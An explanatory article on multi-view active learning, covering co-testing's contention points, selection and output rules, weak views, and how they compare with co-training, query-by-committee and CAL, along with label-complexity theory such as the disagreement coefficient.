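# Multi-view active learning: asking for labels where views disagree

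## What is active learning, and what does a second view add?

Multi-view active learning is a way to train classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, with few human-supplied labels. It applies when each example has two or more separate descriptions, called views. A web page, for instance, has its own text and the text of the links that point to it. The method trains one classifier on each view, runs them all on unlabeled examples, and has a person label some of the examples on which the classifiers disagree. Ion Muslea, Steven Minton and Craig Knoblock introduced the first such method, co-testing, in 2000. They combined two previously separate lines of work: active learning, in which the program picks the examples that a person labels, and multi-view learning, which uses more than one description of the same thing.

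### Labels as the scarce resource

In many classification tasks, examples are easy to collect, but labeling them takes a lot of human work. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, give the example of web pages. A crawler can easily collect huge numbers of them, but someone has to read each page to decide whether it is a course home page. Dasgupta, in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy*, points to genome projects, which produce vast numbers of peptide sequences, while a reliable structural label for even one sequence takes time and close attention. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, reports that labeling the roughly 15 million images in ImageNet took 48,940 annotators in 167 countries more than two years.

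Random sampling is even less effective when a category is rare. In *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, Lewis and Gale (1994) consider a category that covers one text in a thousand, and a budget of 500 labels. A random sample of 500 texts has about a 61% chance of containing no member of the category, and a classifier can't learn to distinguish members from non-members using only negative examples.

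In passive learning, someone labels every example in a random sample and the program trains on the result. In active learning, the program trains on a few labels, uses the resulting classifier to choose the next example, gets that label from a person, and repeats. Some early systems generated the examples they asked about, which worked badly for handwriting. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) reports that many of the images Baum and Lang's program generated contained no recognizable character. Choosing among real examples avoids this problem. In the stream-based version, examples arrive one at a time, and the program either asks for the label or skips the example. In the pool-based version, which co-testing uses, the program has a fixed collection of unlabeled examples and can examine all of them before each question.

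### Binary search on a line

The standard example of how active learning can save labels involves classifying numbers between 0 and 1. Numbers at or above a hidden threshold w have label 1, and numbers below it have label 0. The task is to estimate w closely enough that the resulting classifier mislabels at most a fraction ε of new numbers drawn uniformly at random.

This small example illustrates most of the theory's vocabulary. A hypothesis is any candidate rule for assigning labels, so here each possible threshold is a hypothesis. The version space is the set of hypotheses consistent with all labels seen so far, which here is the segment between the largest number labeled 0 and the smallest number labeled 1. In the realizable case, some hypothesis in the class makes no errors. That holds here because the true rule is a threshold. Label complexity is the number of labels needed to reach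 a given error with a given confidence. *Pool-based Active Learning as Noisy Lossy Compression* (2026) defines it more briefly as the minimum number of labels required for a target error. Many papers call the same quantity sample complexity.

With random labels, progress slows as the version space shrinks. A new label is informative only if its number falls inside the remaining segment, and once that segment is 0.02 long, about 98 in 100 random numbers fall outside it. Suppose the learner uses the smallest number labeled 1 as its threshold. Its error exceeds ε only if none of the n random numbers landed in the stretch of length ε just above w, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Getting this probability below 5% takes about 3/ε labels, usually written as 1/ε without the constant.

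Binary search needs far fewer labels. The program draws just as many numbers but leaves them unlabeled and sorts them. Their hidden labels form a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s, so the program asks for the label of the middle number. If it is 1, the change is at or to the left of that number; if it is 0, the change is to the right. Each answer halves the possible positions for the change, so about log₂(1/ε) answers determine every label in the pool.

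| Target error ε | Random labels, about 1/ε | Binary search, about log₂(1/ε) | Random labels for 95% confidence | Binary search over a pool of that size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7 | 300 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 12 |

By the simple count, cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% takes 900 more labels with passive learning and three more with active learning. The number of unlabeled examples needed still grows as 1/ε. The search also relies on correct answers, because one wrong answer can make it discard the half that contains w.

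This saving does not always carry over well to richer problems, even with perfect labels. Dasgupta places m points on a circle and lets the hypotheses be straight lines, with positive points on one side and negative points on the other. A line can separate any single point from the rest. If every point is in fact negative, the learner has to ask for all m labels, because any point it has not asked about could still be the only positive one. If the target is instead picked uniformly from all the labelings that a line can produce, the expected number of labels is on the order of log m. The saving therefore depends on the hypothesis class, the data, and which hypothesis is true.

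Halving the version space does not always halve the error. Freund and colleagues show this with two thresholds, where each example carries a tag, 1 or 2, that determines which threshold applies. The version space is a rectangle, and a well-placed question halves one of its sides. Ten questions about the first threshold shrink the area to 1/1,024 of its original size, and so do five questions about each threshold. But the error depends on the lengths of the sides. A classifier that picks each threshold at random from what remains has an expected error of one third at first. This falls to about one sixth after ten questions about the first threshold, and to about 0.01 after five about each.

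### Two rules that use a single view

Uncertainty sampling needs only one classifier, provided that its output includes a usable measure of certainty. Lewis and Gale, who named the rule, train a classifier on the labels so far, compute the probability that each unlabeled example belongs to the category, request labels for the examples with probabilities closest to 0.5, then retrain and repeat. They tested the rule on ten categories of Associated Press headlines, with a training pool of 319,463 titles, starting from three positive titles and adding four labels at a time. In the best case, it matched the effectiveness of random sampling with 500 times fewer labels. The categories were rare (the most common covered about one title in 200), and random sampling is most wasteful for rare categories. The rule's weakness is that it relies on one classifier. If the classifier gives a wrong answer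 with a probability near 0 or 1, the rule tends to pass over that example. Lewis and Gale list underestimation of the true uncertainty among the approach's theoretical failings.

Query-by-committee uses a vote instead of a probability. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed drawing several hypotheses at random from the version space and asking about an input that half of them label positive and half negative. Freund and colleagues analyze the smallest committee, which has two members. The program takes a random unlabeled example, draws two hypotheses from the version space and compares their labels. If the labels match, it discards the example; if they differ, it asks for the true label and removes every hypothesis that got it wrong. It stops after a long enough run of matches. When an example divides the version space into fractions F and 1 − F, the two members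 differ on it with probability 2F(1 − F), which is highest for an even split, so the program tends to ask informative questions without computing how informative they are. It also avoids the problem with the two thresholds, because the longer side of the rectangle produces more disagreements than the shorter one. Freund and colleagues prove that if the expected information from each question stays above a fixed minimum, on the order of log(1/ε) labels are enough, chosen from about 1/ε unlabeled examples (up to logarithmic factors). The proof assumes noiseless labels. The procedure also requires drawing hypotheses at random from the version space, and there is no known way to do that for many practical learning algorithms.

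### What counts as a view

Both of these rules normally pool all the features of an example, but Blum and Mitchell split them into views. A view is one of several disjoint sets of features that describe the same example. With two views, an example x becomes a pair (x₁, x₂). For a web page, x₁ is the words on the page and x₂ is the words in links to it. The phrase "research interests" on the page suggests a faculty home page, as does "my advisor" in a link, and a program can use either clue without the other. Television broadcasts can similarly be split into picture and sound, and speech into sound and lip movement.

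The theory asks for up to three properties of such a pair:

- **Sufficiency.** Each view is enough, by itself, to determine the label. Some rule f₁ gets every label right from x₁ alone, and some rule f₂ gets every label right from x₂ alone. With unlimited labels one could throw either view away.
- **Compatibility.** The two target rules give the same label to every example that actually occurs, so that the probability of f₁(x₁) ≠ f₂(x₂) is zero. Xu, Tao and Xu (2013), in *A Survey on Multi-view Learning*, state a looser version in which the two match with high probability.
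- **Conditional independence.** Once the label is known, one view carries no further information about the other: Pr(x₁ | x₂, label) = Pr(x₁ | label). Among faculty pages, those that contain "research interests" would attract links with "my advisor" exactly as often as those that do not.

Two views that are sufficient in this strict sense are automatically compatible, because both rules give the true label. Compatibility is still worth naming separately because unlabeled data can test it. If a candidate rule for the page text and a candidate rule for the link text contradict each other on an unlabeled page, at least one of them must be wrong.

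A second view can also let one label apply to more examples. Two pages with identical text must share a label, even if their links differ, and so must two pages with identical link text. Chains of these matches connect unlabeled examples into groups, and labeling one example in a group determines the labels of the rest. If there are k groups, k labels are enough, one from each group. Real pages seldom repeat each other word for word, so this simplified case illustrates the mechanism but is not a practical method.

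Conditional independence is the doubtful assumption of the three. Blum and Mitchell first call it somewhat plausible, since the person who writes a link usually didn't write the page it points to. They then prove that, under this assumption, unlabeled data alone can turn an only slightly informative predictor on one view into an accurate classifier, provided that an algorithm can learn that type of concept from randomly corrupted labels. They see such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the assumption. Xu and colleagues call it usually too strong to hold in practice. At the opposite extreme, if x₁ and x₂ are always identical, the second view adds nothing.

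### Two uses of the same unlabeled data

Blum and Mitchell used their two views in an algorithm they called co-training. It starts from a few labeled examples and trains one classifier per view. Each classifier then labels the unlabeled examples it is most confident about. The algorithm adds these to a shared training set, as if a person had labeled them, and retrains both classifiers. An example that is easy to classify from the page text may be hard to classify from the links, so each classifier in effect supplies the other with labels.

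Blum and Mitchell tested co-training on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, 22% of them course home pages. Training began with 12 labeled pages, three positive and nine negative. In each of 30 rounds, the page classifier and the link classifier each added one page they rated positive and three they rated negative, for a total of at most 240 machine-made labels. Averaged over five random divisions of the data, the combined classifier's error fell from 11.1% with the 12 human labels alone to 5.0%. The page classifier's error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain few words. The test covered one data set and one category, and Blum and Mitchell call the results preliminary.

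Like co-training, multi-view active learning starts with one classifier per view and a large supply of unlabeled examples, but it selects different examples from that supply. In *Active Learning with Multiple Views*, Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2006) describe co-training and related methods as bootstrapping the views from each other. Their own method looks for contention points, which are unlabeled examples that the classifiers of different views label differently, and asks a person to label one. Because the two answers can't both be right, the person's label is certain to reveal a mistake by at least one classifier. Uncertainty sampling has no such guarantee, because the classifier may already have predicted the right label with low confidence.

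Co-training's extra labels come from the classifiers rather than a person, but some are wrong, and a confident mistake in one view becomes training data for the other. Pierce and Cardie addressed this by having a user correct the machine-made labels. A person has to label each contention point, but the label is as reliable as that person. In principle, co-training and querying contention points also work well together. Muslea and colleagues describe hybrids that alternate between them. The machine-made labels improve the classifiers, whose disagreements then make better questions, and the human answers give the next round of machine labeling a more accurate start.

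Co-training and multi-view active learning use disagreement differently. Work following Blum and Mitchell showed that, for independent and compatible views, the share of unlabeled examples on which the classifiers disagree, called contention points, is an upper bound on the error of each classifier. Several variants of co-training therefore explicitly try to reduce that share. Multi-view active learning chooses which examples to have labeled from among the contention points, so an example to which both classifiers give the same wrong label is not a candidate. Co-training does not detect such errors either, and may add the wrong label to the training set if one classifier is confident enough.

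## How does co-testing choose what to ask?

Co-testing is a family of algorithms that share the same loop but differ in how they pick a contention point to ask about and how they turn the views' classifiers into a single classifier at the end. Muslea and colleagues offer several options for each choice because the best one depends on the data and the learning algorithm.

### The loop

The program starts with a few labeled examples, many unlabeled ones, two or more views, a budget of questions, and a base learner, which is any algorithm that trains a classifier from labeled examples. It then works through these steps:

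1. Train one classifier per view. Each classifier learns from all the labeled examples but uses only its own view's features.
2. Run every classifier on every unlabeled example and collect the contention points. With more than two views, an example is a contention point if at least two classifiers give it different labels.
3. Select one contention point.
4. Get its label from a person and add the example to the labeled set.
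5. Go back to step 1, until the budget runs out or no contention points remain.
6. Build the output classifier from the views' classifiers.

Each label can be used to train the classifiers in every view, because it applies to the whole example. If someone labels a web page as a course home page, both the page-text classifier and the link-text classifier get a new training example, even if only one of them had misclassified the page.

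Finding contention points requires only predicted labels from the base learner, unlike uncertainty sampling and query-by-committee. Muslea and colleagues also mention that a selection method too slow to run on the whole pool may be fast enough to run on the contention points alone.

### Faculty by salary or by office number

*Selective Sampling With Redundant Views* (Muslea, Minton and Knoblock, 2000) illustrates the loop with the task of separating faculty from other staff in a computer science department. Only faculty earn more than $65,000, and only faculty have offices numbered below 300, so either feature is enough. Each view is a single number, salary or office number, and each classifier is a threshold. The base learner finds the two labeled people from different classes whose values are closest together and puts the threshold halfway between them.

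The paper's chart shows thresholds of $50,000 and 400 at the start, $50,000 and 300 after one question, and $65,000 and 300 after two. It gives no values for individual employees, so this table uses invented ones that produce the same thresholds.

| Stage | Closest salaries from different classes | Salary threshold | Closest offices from different classes | Office threshold | Next person to ask about |
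| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | $28,000 and $72,000 | $50,000 | 290 and 510 | 400 | Earns $15,000, office 310 |
| After one answer | $28,000 and $72,000 | $50,000 | 290 and 310 | 300 | Earns $58,000, office 600 |
| After two answers | $58,000 and $72,000 | $65,000 | 290 and 310 | 300 | Nobody |

The first person is a contention point because the salary classifier predicts non-faculty and the office classifier predicts faculty. The answer is non-faculty. The office view now has a non-faculty example at 310, much closer to the faculty member in office 290 than the previous one at 510, so its threshold drops to 300. The second person's salary is above $50,000, so the salary classifier predicts faculty, while the office classifier predicts non-faculty. The answer is again non-faculty, and the salary threshold rises to $65,000. The two classifiers now agree on everyone in the pool,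 so the loop stops.

The first answer shrinks the range of possible office thresholds from 220 numbers to 20. Uncertainty sampling on office numbers alone would ask about someone near office 400, where either answer leaves a range of about 110. It would need four such questions to get below 20. Co-testing does better here because the salary view identifies a person the office classifier gets badly wrong.

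With these invented values, though, the first answer could have come from the salary view instead of a person. Every salary threshold consistent with the labels is at least $28,000, so someone who earns $15,000 must be non-faculty. Co-training uses this kind of inference. Muslea and colleagues analyzed an idealized version of the staff problem, with no noise and with views that are independent given the label. Starting from one labeled example of each class, co-training needs no further labels, while co-testing with the aggressive rule described below needs up to four. When each class contains subgroups, such as postdocs and graduate students among the non-faculty, co-training may fail to find the thresholds, depending on which examples it starts with. Aggressive co-testing finds them with high probability using at most two questions per subgroup.

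### Three ways to pick a contention point

The simplest rule, which Muslea and colleagues call naive, picks a contention point at random. It works with any base learner and makes no assumption about noise. It is the natural choice when the classifiers give poor confidence scores or none.

The aggressive rule looks for a strong contradiction. For each contention point x, it takes the confidence of the least confident classifier, and it asks about the point where this number is highest:

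Q = arg max over contention points x of [ minᵢ Confidence(hᵢ(x)) ]

Here hᵢ is the classifier for view i, and "arg max" means the x that gives the largest value. With two views, a high minimum means that both classifiers are confident but disagree, so at least one is confidently wrong. Correcting such a mistake can remove far more than half of a version space.

Muslea and colleagues' 2000 paper describes an extreme case. Suppose each view has 1,000 hypotheses left, and an unlabeled example is positive under only one hypothesis in the first view but under 999 in the second. A "positive" answer leaves one hypothesis in the first view, and a "negative" answer leaves one in the second. Either way, one question finishes the learning in one view, whereas halving the number of hypotheses with each question would take ten questions.

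The aggressive rule suits data with little or no noise. On noisy data, a confident contradiction may come from a bad example, such as one with a corrupted feature or a wrong label, rather than from a bad classifier. The rule may then use most of its questions on these examples.

For noisy data, Muslea and colleagues recommend the conservative rule, which picks the contention point with the smallest gap between the most and the least confident classifier:

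Q = arg min over contention points x of [ maxᵢ Confidence(hᵢ(x)) − minᵢ Confidence(hᵢ(x)) ]

With two views, the conservative rule picks the contention point where the views are closest to equally confident in their conflicting predictions. If the output classifier follows the more confident view, this amounts to uncertainty sampling on that classifier, restricted to contention points.

The table below applies the rules to three invented contention points. It includes the sum of the two confidences because the first question in the 2000 paper was the point with the largest sum of distances to the two thresholds. In their 2002 account of the same example, Muslea and colleagues use the smaller of the two distances instead, which matches the later formula.

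| Contention point | Confidence, view 1 | Confidence, view 2 | Sum | Lowest | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.99 | 0.75 | **1.74** | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.70 | **0.80** | 0.10 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.54 | 1.09 | 0.54 | **0.01** |

Ranking by the sum picks A, the aggressive rule picks B, and the conservative rule picks C. The sum can be large even when one classifier is hesitant, as long as the other is very confident. The aggressive rule avoids this by using the minimum. The conservative rule ignores the level of confidence, so a point where both classifiers are 99% confident scores the same as one where both are at 51%. It therefore does not always avoid the confident contradictions that cause trouble on noisy data.

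Both confidence-based rules also assume that scores from different views are comparable. A program must put a distance of 90 office numbers and a distance of $35,000 on a common scale before it can determine which is smaller. In practice, the choice of rule may depend on the base learner. Muslea and colleagues used the naive rule in two of their three classification tests because the learners' confidence estimates were unreliable or missing.

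### From several classifiers to one

After the last question, the program still has one classifier per view but must make a single prediction for each new example. Muslea and colleagues describe three output rules.

A weighted vote adds up, for each possible label, the confidence of the classifiers that predict it, and outputs the label with the largest total:

h_out(x) = arg max over labels l of [ sum of Confidence(hᵢ(x)) over all i with hᵢ(x) = l ]

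With two views, this means following the more confident classifier when the two disagree. A majority vote uses the same formula but gives each classifier a weight of 1. It is meant for learners without reliable confidence scores, and it requires at least three views because two classifiers that disagree always tie.

Winner-takes-all keeps only one view's classifier, the one that made the fewest mistakes on the examples the program asked a person to label. This is the obvious choice for two views without confidence scores, and it needs no extra labels because the person has already labeled those examples.

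It is reasonable to compare two classifiers only on contention points, because wherever they agree, they are both right or both wrong. Any difference between their error rates has to come from the contention points. The count of mistakes is still a rough guide, because it includes mistakes from early rounds, before most of the training, and because the aggressive and conservative rules don't sample contention points evenly. It also doesn't measure the winner's overall accuracy, because it leaves out the agreement region, the examples to which all the classifiers give the same label.

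### A rare value that misleads a committee

The second example problem in the 2000 paper has 10,000 true-or-false attributes, divided into two views. An example is positive if the first three attributes of view 1 are all true. By construction, these are also exactly the examples in which the first three attributes of view 2 are all false, so either view alone is enough to determine the label. The problem is difficult because the fourth attribute of view 1 is true in 99% of examples but is unrelated to the label.

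The base learner is FIND-S, which produces the most specific rule that fits all the positive examples. It starts by requiring every attribute value in the first positive example, then drops a requirement whenever a later positive example has a different value for that attribute. It quickly drops irrelevant attributes that vary a lot, but keeps the fourth attribute until it reaches a positive example where that attribute is false. If such examples are as rare among positives as they are overall, ten random positive examples have about a 90% chance of containing none.

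Now suppose a committee trains on all 10,000 attributes. Every member will probably require the fourth attribute to be true, and so label an example negative when that attribute is false. Some of these examples are really positive, but the algorithm never queries their labels because the members agree. After several queries all the members are identical, and learning stops with the unnecessary requirement still in place.

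With co-testing, the classifier for view 1 learns the same faulty rule, but the classifier for view 2 can't, because the fourth attribute isn't among its features. The two classifiers disagree on exactly the positive examples in which that attribute is false. These are the only contention points left, so co-testing will query one of them even if it chooses among contention points at random. The person labels it positive, FIND-S drops the requirement, and both classifiers are then correct.

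The argument still works if view 1 contains two such attributes. If there is one in each view, each classifier wrongly rejects some positive examples. The classifiers disagree on a positive example with only one of the two rare values, and its label shows which classifier is wrong. The method fails if the two rare values always occur together, because both classifiers then reject the same positive examples. Each of these is a shared error, an example in the agreement region whose common label is wrong. Muslea and colleagues consider this highly unlikely, which is reasonable if the attributes are unrelated but less so if they have a common cause.

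The example also depends on how the committee's members are chosen. Here FIND-S produces them all from the same or overlapping examples, so they share its bias toward specific rules. Members drawn at random from the entire version space, as Seung and colleagues proposed, would include rules that ignore the fourth attribute, so the committee would disagree about the examples that matter. The failure therefore occurs in committees whose members all make the same mistake, and using more than one view is one way to prevent that.

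### Does every contention point reveal a mistake?

Muslea and colleagues claim that at least one view is guaranteed to be wrong at every contention point. This is hard to dispute logically, and it doesn't require the views to be independent or even accurate.

With two classes and two views, exactly one classifier is wrong at each contention point. With more classes, both may be wrong. For example, one of Muslea and colleagues' test problems has seven classes, so one classifier could put an example of class 3 in class 1 while the other puts it in class 5. The correct label would then correct both classifiers, which makes such questions especially valuable.

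Mistakes matter most for base learners that change only when they misclassify an example. Muslea and colleagues name decision trees and STALKER, their program for extracting data from web pages, as learners of this type.

The guarantee requires a fixed correct label and an answer that matches it. If two careful people would label the same page differently, a contention point may only show that the page is ambiguous. If the person answers incorrectly, the program treats the correct classifier as mistaken and trains it on the wrong label. In their analysis of the staff problem, Muslea and colleagues assume no noise and note that asking about a mislabeled example is either uninformative or misleading.

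A mistake may be impossible to correct even if the person answers every question correctly. Muslea and colleagues give the example of three links that all contain the text "Neural Nets". Two lead to course home pages and the third to a list of publications. A classifier that uses only the link text has to give all three the same label. If it labels them as courses, it is wrong about the publications page, and the page-text classifier may well disagree, which makes that page a contention point. The person's answer reveals the mistake, but the link classifier can't fix it without getting the two course pages wrong. Since the page-text classifier was already right, the question accomplishes little.

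This is why the usefulness of a question depends on compatible views, although the guarantee doesn't. In *Multi-view Active Learning*, Muslea calls contention points "fixable mistakes" when the views are compatible and each permits perfect learning. In the course-page experiment, where links contain only a few words, Muslea and colleagues avoided the aggressive rule because most of the confident contradictions were link-text mistakes that no label could fix.

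Co-testing can also stop asking too early. It stops when no contention points remain. In the staff example, both thresholds are correct by then, but co-testing would also stop if both classifiers had learned the same wrong boundary. The views therefore have to differ enough for their classifiers to make at least some different mistakes.

### Help from a view that can't do the job alone

Every view so far has been what Muslea and colleagues call strong, meaning that it is sufficient, at least in principle, for learning the target concept. *Active Learning with Strong and Weak Views* (Muslea, Minton and Knoblock, 2003) extended co-testing to weak views, which are sufficient only for learning a concept strictly more general or more specific than the target. An email's sender, for instance, may be enough to tell work messages from personal ones but not to choose the right subfolder. A program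 can learn the broader distinction very accurately from the sender, but the task requires the narrower one, so a weak view is different from a view with noisy or incomplete features.

Co-testing's main application is wrapper induction, which means learning rules that extract a particular item from web pages with a common layout. To find a restaurant's phone number, for example, one rule reads forward from the top of the page until it reaches the word "Phone". Another reads backward from the end, past the word "Fax", to the nearest number in parentheses. The text before the item and the text after it are strong views because either is enough to locate the number. The item's format is a weak view. The pattern of a parenthesized number, a second number, a dash and a third number fits phone numbers in general, including the restaurant's fax number.

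When there is a weak view, Muslea and colleagues count only disagreements between strong views as contention points. A weak view would disagree with the strong ones so often that most questions would be about its errors, and correcting those errors isn't the goal. The weak view still helps select questions and build the output.

The program looks for contention points where the weak view disagrees with both strong views, and asks for the label of the one where the weak view is most confident. Both strong classifiers are probably wrong there, so the label reduces both version spaces. No such point exists when there are only two possible labels, because the strong views predict different labels at a contention point and the weak view must agree with one of them. Such points can exist in extraction, where every string on the page is a possible answer.

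For phone numbers, the weak view learns constraints from the labeled examples, such as the number of tokens (words, numbers and punctuation marks), the types of token allowed, and the patterns at the start and end. The program counts how many constraints each extracted string violates, n₁ for the forward rule's string and n₂ for the backward rule's. It then selects the page with the largest min(n₁, n₂) to be labeled next. Here are three invented pages, with four constraints: six tokens, only numbers and punctuation, a parenthesized number at the start, and two numbers joined by a dash at the end.

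| Page | Forward rule extracts | n₁ | Backward rule extracts | n₂ | min(n₁, n₂) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (800) 111-1717 | 0 | (616) 111-2020, the fax number | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Italian | 4 | (800) 111-1717 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | toll free | 4 | 111-1717 | 2 | 2 |

The program asks about page 3, where neither string looks like a complete phone number. On page 2, one rule is clearly wrong but the other is probably right, so a label would probably correct only one. The weak view may be mistaken, for example about a foreign number in an unfamiliar format, but the program would still be asking about a contention point, where at least one strong rule is wrong.

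When the two rules extract different strings, the output classifier uses the weak view to choose the one that violates fewer constraints. This picks the phone number on page 2, but it doesn't help on page 1, where both strings have the right format.

A weak view can also be too specific. Muslea and colleagues cite DISCOTEX, a system that Nahm and Mooney built to extract details from job postings. Its main rules find each item in the text. A second set of rules predicts an item from the others. For example, if a job requires C++ and CORBA (a standard for connecting programs), one rule predicts that it involves Windows. These prediction rules cover too few cases to work alone, but they can fill in an item when the main rules find nothing. DISCOTEX used them only to produce its output, not to choose which examples to label.

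Co-testing does not use the weak view when the strong views agree. If the forward and backward rules extract the same string, the program accepts it, even if the string violates every constraint learned in the weak view.

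## How does this differ from disagreement within a single view?

Co-testing accepts any label on which the strong views' classifiers agree, without checking it. An older algorithm also requests labels only where there is disagreement, but it compares all the hypotheses still possible in a single view. If the task has no noise, any label on which all those hypotheses agree is certain to be right. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) called this approach selective sampling in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, and later papers call the algorithm CAL, after the researchers' initials.

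### Asking only where the version space is split

CAL takes random unlabeled examples one at a time. If two hypotheses in the version space give an example different labels, CAL gets the correct label from a person and removes every hypothesis that gave a different one. If all the hypotheses give the same label, CAL records that label. The examples on which at least two remaining hypotheses disagree make up the region of uncertainty.

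Suppose a program must find a threshold at 0.5 and receives 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1. It needs to request a number's label only if the threshold could still be on either side of that number. On average, it requests about 14 labels and infers the other 986 or so. Binary search would need about ten because it picks the middle uncertain number instead of a random one. Both methods produce the same 1,000 correct labels as a passive learner that requests all of them.

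The size of the region also limits the error. The true rule is a consistent hypothesis, so any other consistent hypothesis can differ from it only inside the region. If 3% of examples fall there, every consistent hypothesis has an error of at most 3%. Cohn and colleagues point out that labeling another random example would also have a 3% chance of teaching the program anything.

CAL is hard to run exactly, because the program has to determine whether any two consistent hypotheses disagree about a point. Even for rectangles in the plane, negative examples near the corners can give the region of disagreement a complicated outline. For neural networks, Cohn and colleagues first considered a shortcut in which they would train one network and request labels for points where its output fell between 0.1 and 0.9. In their example, the positive examples formed two separate areas, and the initial random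 sample missed one of them. After ten rounds of requests, this method had still not sampled the missed area, because the network confidently classified it as negative.

Their alternative trains two networks that fit all the labels, one that classifies as few examples as positive as possible and one that classifies as many as possible. The program requests labels for points where the two differ. With thresholds on a line, these two extremes give exactly the region of uncertainty, because every other consistent threshold lies between them. With neural networks they only approximate it, since a third consistent network could classify an example as positive when both extremes classify it as negative.

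### What agreement proves

In the realizable case with correct answers, CAL never removes the true rule, because the true rule never gets a label wrong. If all the remaining hypotheses give an example the same label, that label is correct, because the true rule is one of them.

Co-testing compares only one hypothesis per view. Each classifier fits the labels so far, but so do many others, so either could differ from the true rule. The two can therefore agree and both be wrong. These shared errors, described earlier, can occur even with perfect labels and two strong, compatible views.

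The staff example contains such a case. At the start, the salary threshold is $50,000 and the office threshold is 400, so someone who earns $60,000 and has office 350 is classified as faculty in both views. The true thresholds are $65,000 and 300, so this person is not faculty, but co-testing won't query their label because the two classifiers agree. Under CAL, the person's label would count as uncertain in either view. The labels so far allow any salary threshold from $28,000 to $72,000 and any office threshold from 290 to 510, and this person's salary and office number fall inside those ranges.

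Co-testing corrects this shared error indirectly. The first question is about a different person, and the answer lowers the office threshold to 300. The office classifier then predicts non-faculty for the misclassified person, while the salary classifier still predicts faculty, so that person becomes a contention point. If the pool had contained no contention points at the start, neither threshold would have moved and the error would have remained.

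Agreement between views can still be good evidence. For example, if the views are independent given the label, two wrong classifiers are unlikely to keep making the same mistakes. But this depends on an assumption about the data, whereas CAL's guarantee needs only a perfect hypothesis in the class and correct answers. CAL's guarantee requires more questions, because CAL asks for a label even if only one hypothesis dissents. Query-by-committee is a compromise within one view, since a long run of matches between its randomly drawn hypotheses is statistical evidence that little disagreement remains.

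### Measuring how fast the region shrinks

How many labels CAL needs depends on how quickly the region of uncertainty shrinks as the remaining hypotheses improve. Steve Hanneke introduced a measure of this in 2007, the disagreement coefficient. Let h* be the true rule, and let B(h*, r) be the set of hypotheses that differ from it on at most a fraction r of examples. DIS(B(h*, r)) is the set of examples on which at least two of those hypotheses disagree. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) defines the coefficient as:

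θ(ε) = sup over r > ε of Pr[ DIS(B(h*, r)) ] / r

Here "sup" means the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds. If θ is small, hypotheses that are each nearly right disagree on few examples in total. If θ is large, they may together disagree on a large share of the data, even though each is wrong about only a few examples.

If the true rule is a threshold w on numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the hypotheses within r of it are the thresholds from w − r to w + r. They disagree only on numbers in that interval, which has length 2r (or less if w is near 0 or 1). Dividing by r gives θ = 2, however small ε is.

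The number of labels also depends on the VC dimension d, which is the largest number of points that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds and 3 for straight lines in the plane. In the realizable case, up to logarithmic factors in θ and in the number of rounds, CAL needs about

θ · d · log(1/ε) labels.

To see why, suppose the region currently contains a fraction P of all examples. If every remaining hypothesis had an error of at most P/(2θ), then by the definition of θ they could disagree on at most P/2 of the examples, so the region would shrink by at least half. All the errors lie inside the region, so the program has to reduce the error rate there to 1/(2θ). This takes about θ · d random labels from the region, whatever its size. Halving the region until it contains less than ε of the examples takes log₂(1/ε) rounds. For thresholds, θ and d are constants,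 so the total number of labels is again proportional to log(1/ε).

The coefficient θ is at most 1/ε, because a probability is at most 1 and r is larger than ε. When θ reaches 1/ε, the bound is no better than passive learning's. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) cites Hanneke's result that CAL can improve on passive learning only if θ grows more slowly than 1/ε as ε shrinks.

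### The circle, where the saving disappears

The coefficient is as large as possible in Dasgupta's example, where the points lie on a circle and the hypotheses are straight lines. Suppose every point is negative. A line that cuts off a small arc containing a fraction r of the points mislabels only that fraction, but the arc could be anywhere on the circle. Such lines therefore disagree about every point, so the ratio is 1/r and θ(ε) = 1/ε.

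As Wang and Zhou (2008) explain in *On Multi-View Active Learning and the Combination with Semi-Supervised Learning*, Dasgupta showed that for some target lines, any active learner, whatever its algorithm, needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels to get its error below ε. The circle can be divided into 1/(2ε) arcs, each containing a fraction 2ε of the points. A learner that asks for fewer labels than there are arcs leaves at least one arc unexamined. If all the labels it received were negative, it can't tell whether that arc is negative or positive. The two possibilities differ on 2ε of the points, so whatever classifier it outputs has an error of at least ε under one of them. An error below 1% therefore takes at least 50 labels and an error below 0.1% at least 500, far more than a binary search for a threshold needs.

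The difficulty depends on the target. If the points are spread evenly around the circle and the true line cuts off a fraction p of them, the coefficient stays at 1/p or 4, whichever is larger, once ε is below p. Most of the labels are used to find a positive point, which takes about 1/p random labels. Two binary searches can then locate the ends of the arc. Active learning therefore works well when the line divides the circle in half, but if only one point in a thousand is positive, the program needs about 1,000 labels before it can start searching.

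This also explains why Dasgupta's bound doesn't contradict a more optimistic theorem. In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke (2012) proved that without noise, and for any class with a finite VC dimension, any passive algorithm can be converted into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels, for every nontrivial target and distribution. "Eventually" means as ε shrinks with the target fixed. Dasgupta's bound lets the target depend on ε, so the positive arc can always be too small to find. If every point is negative, a learner could guess this at once and be right, but would still need about 1/ε labels to be sure.

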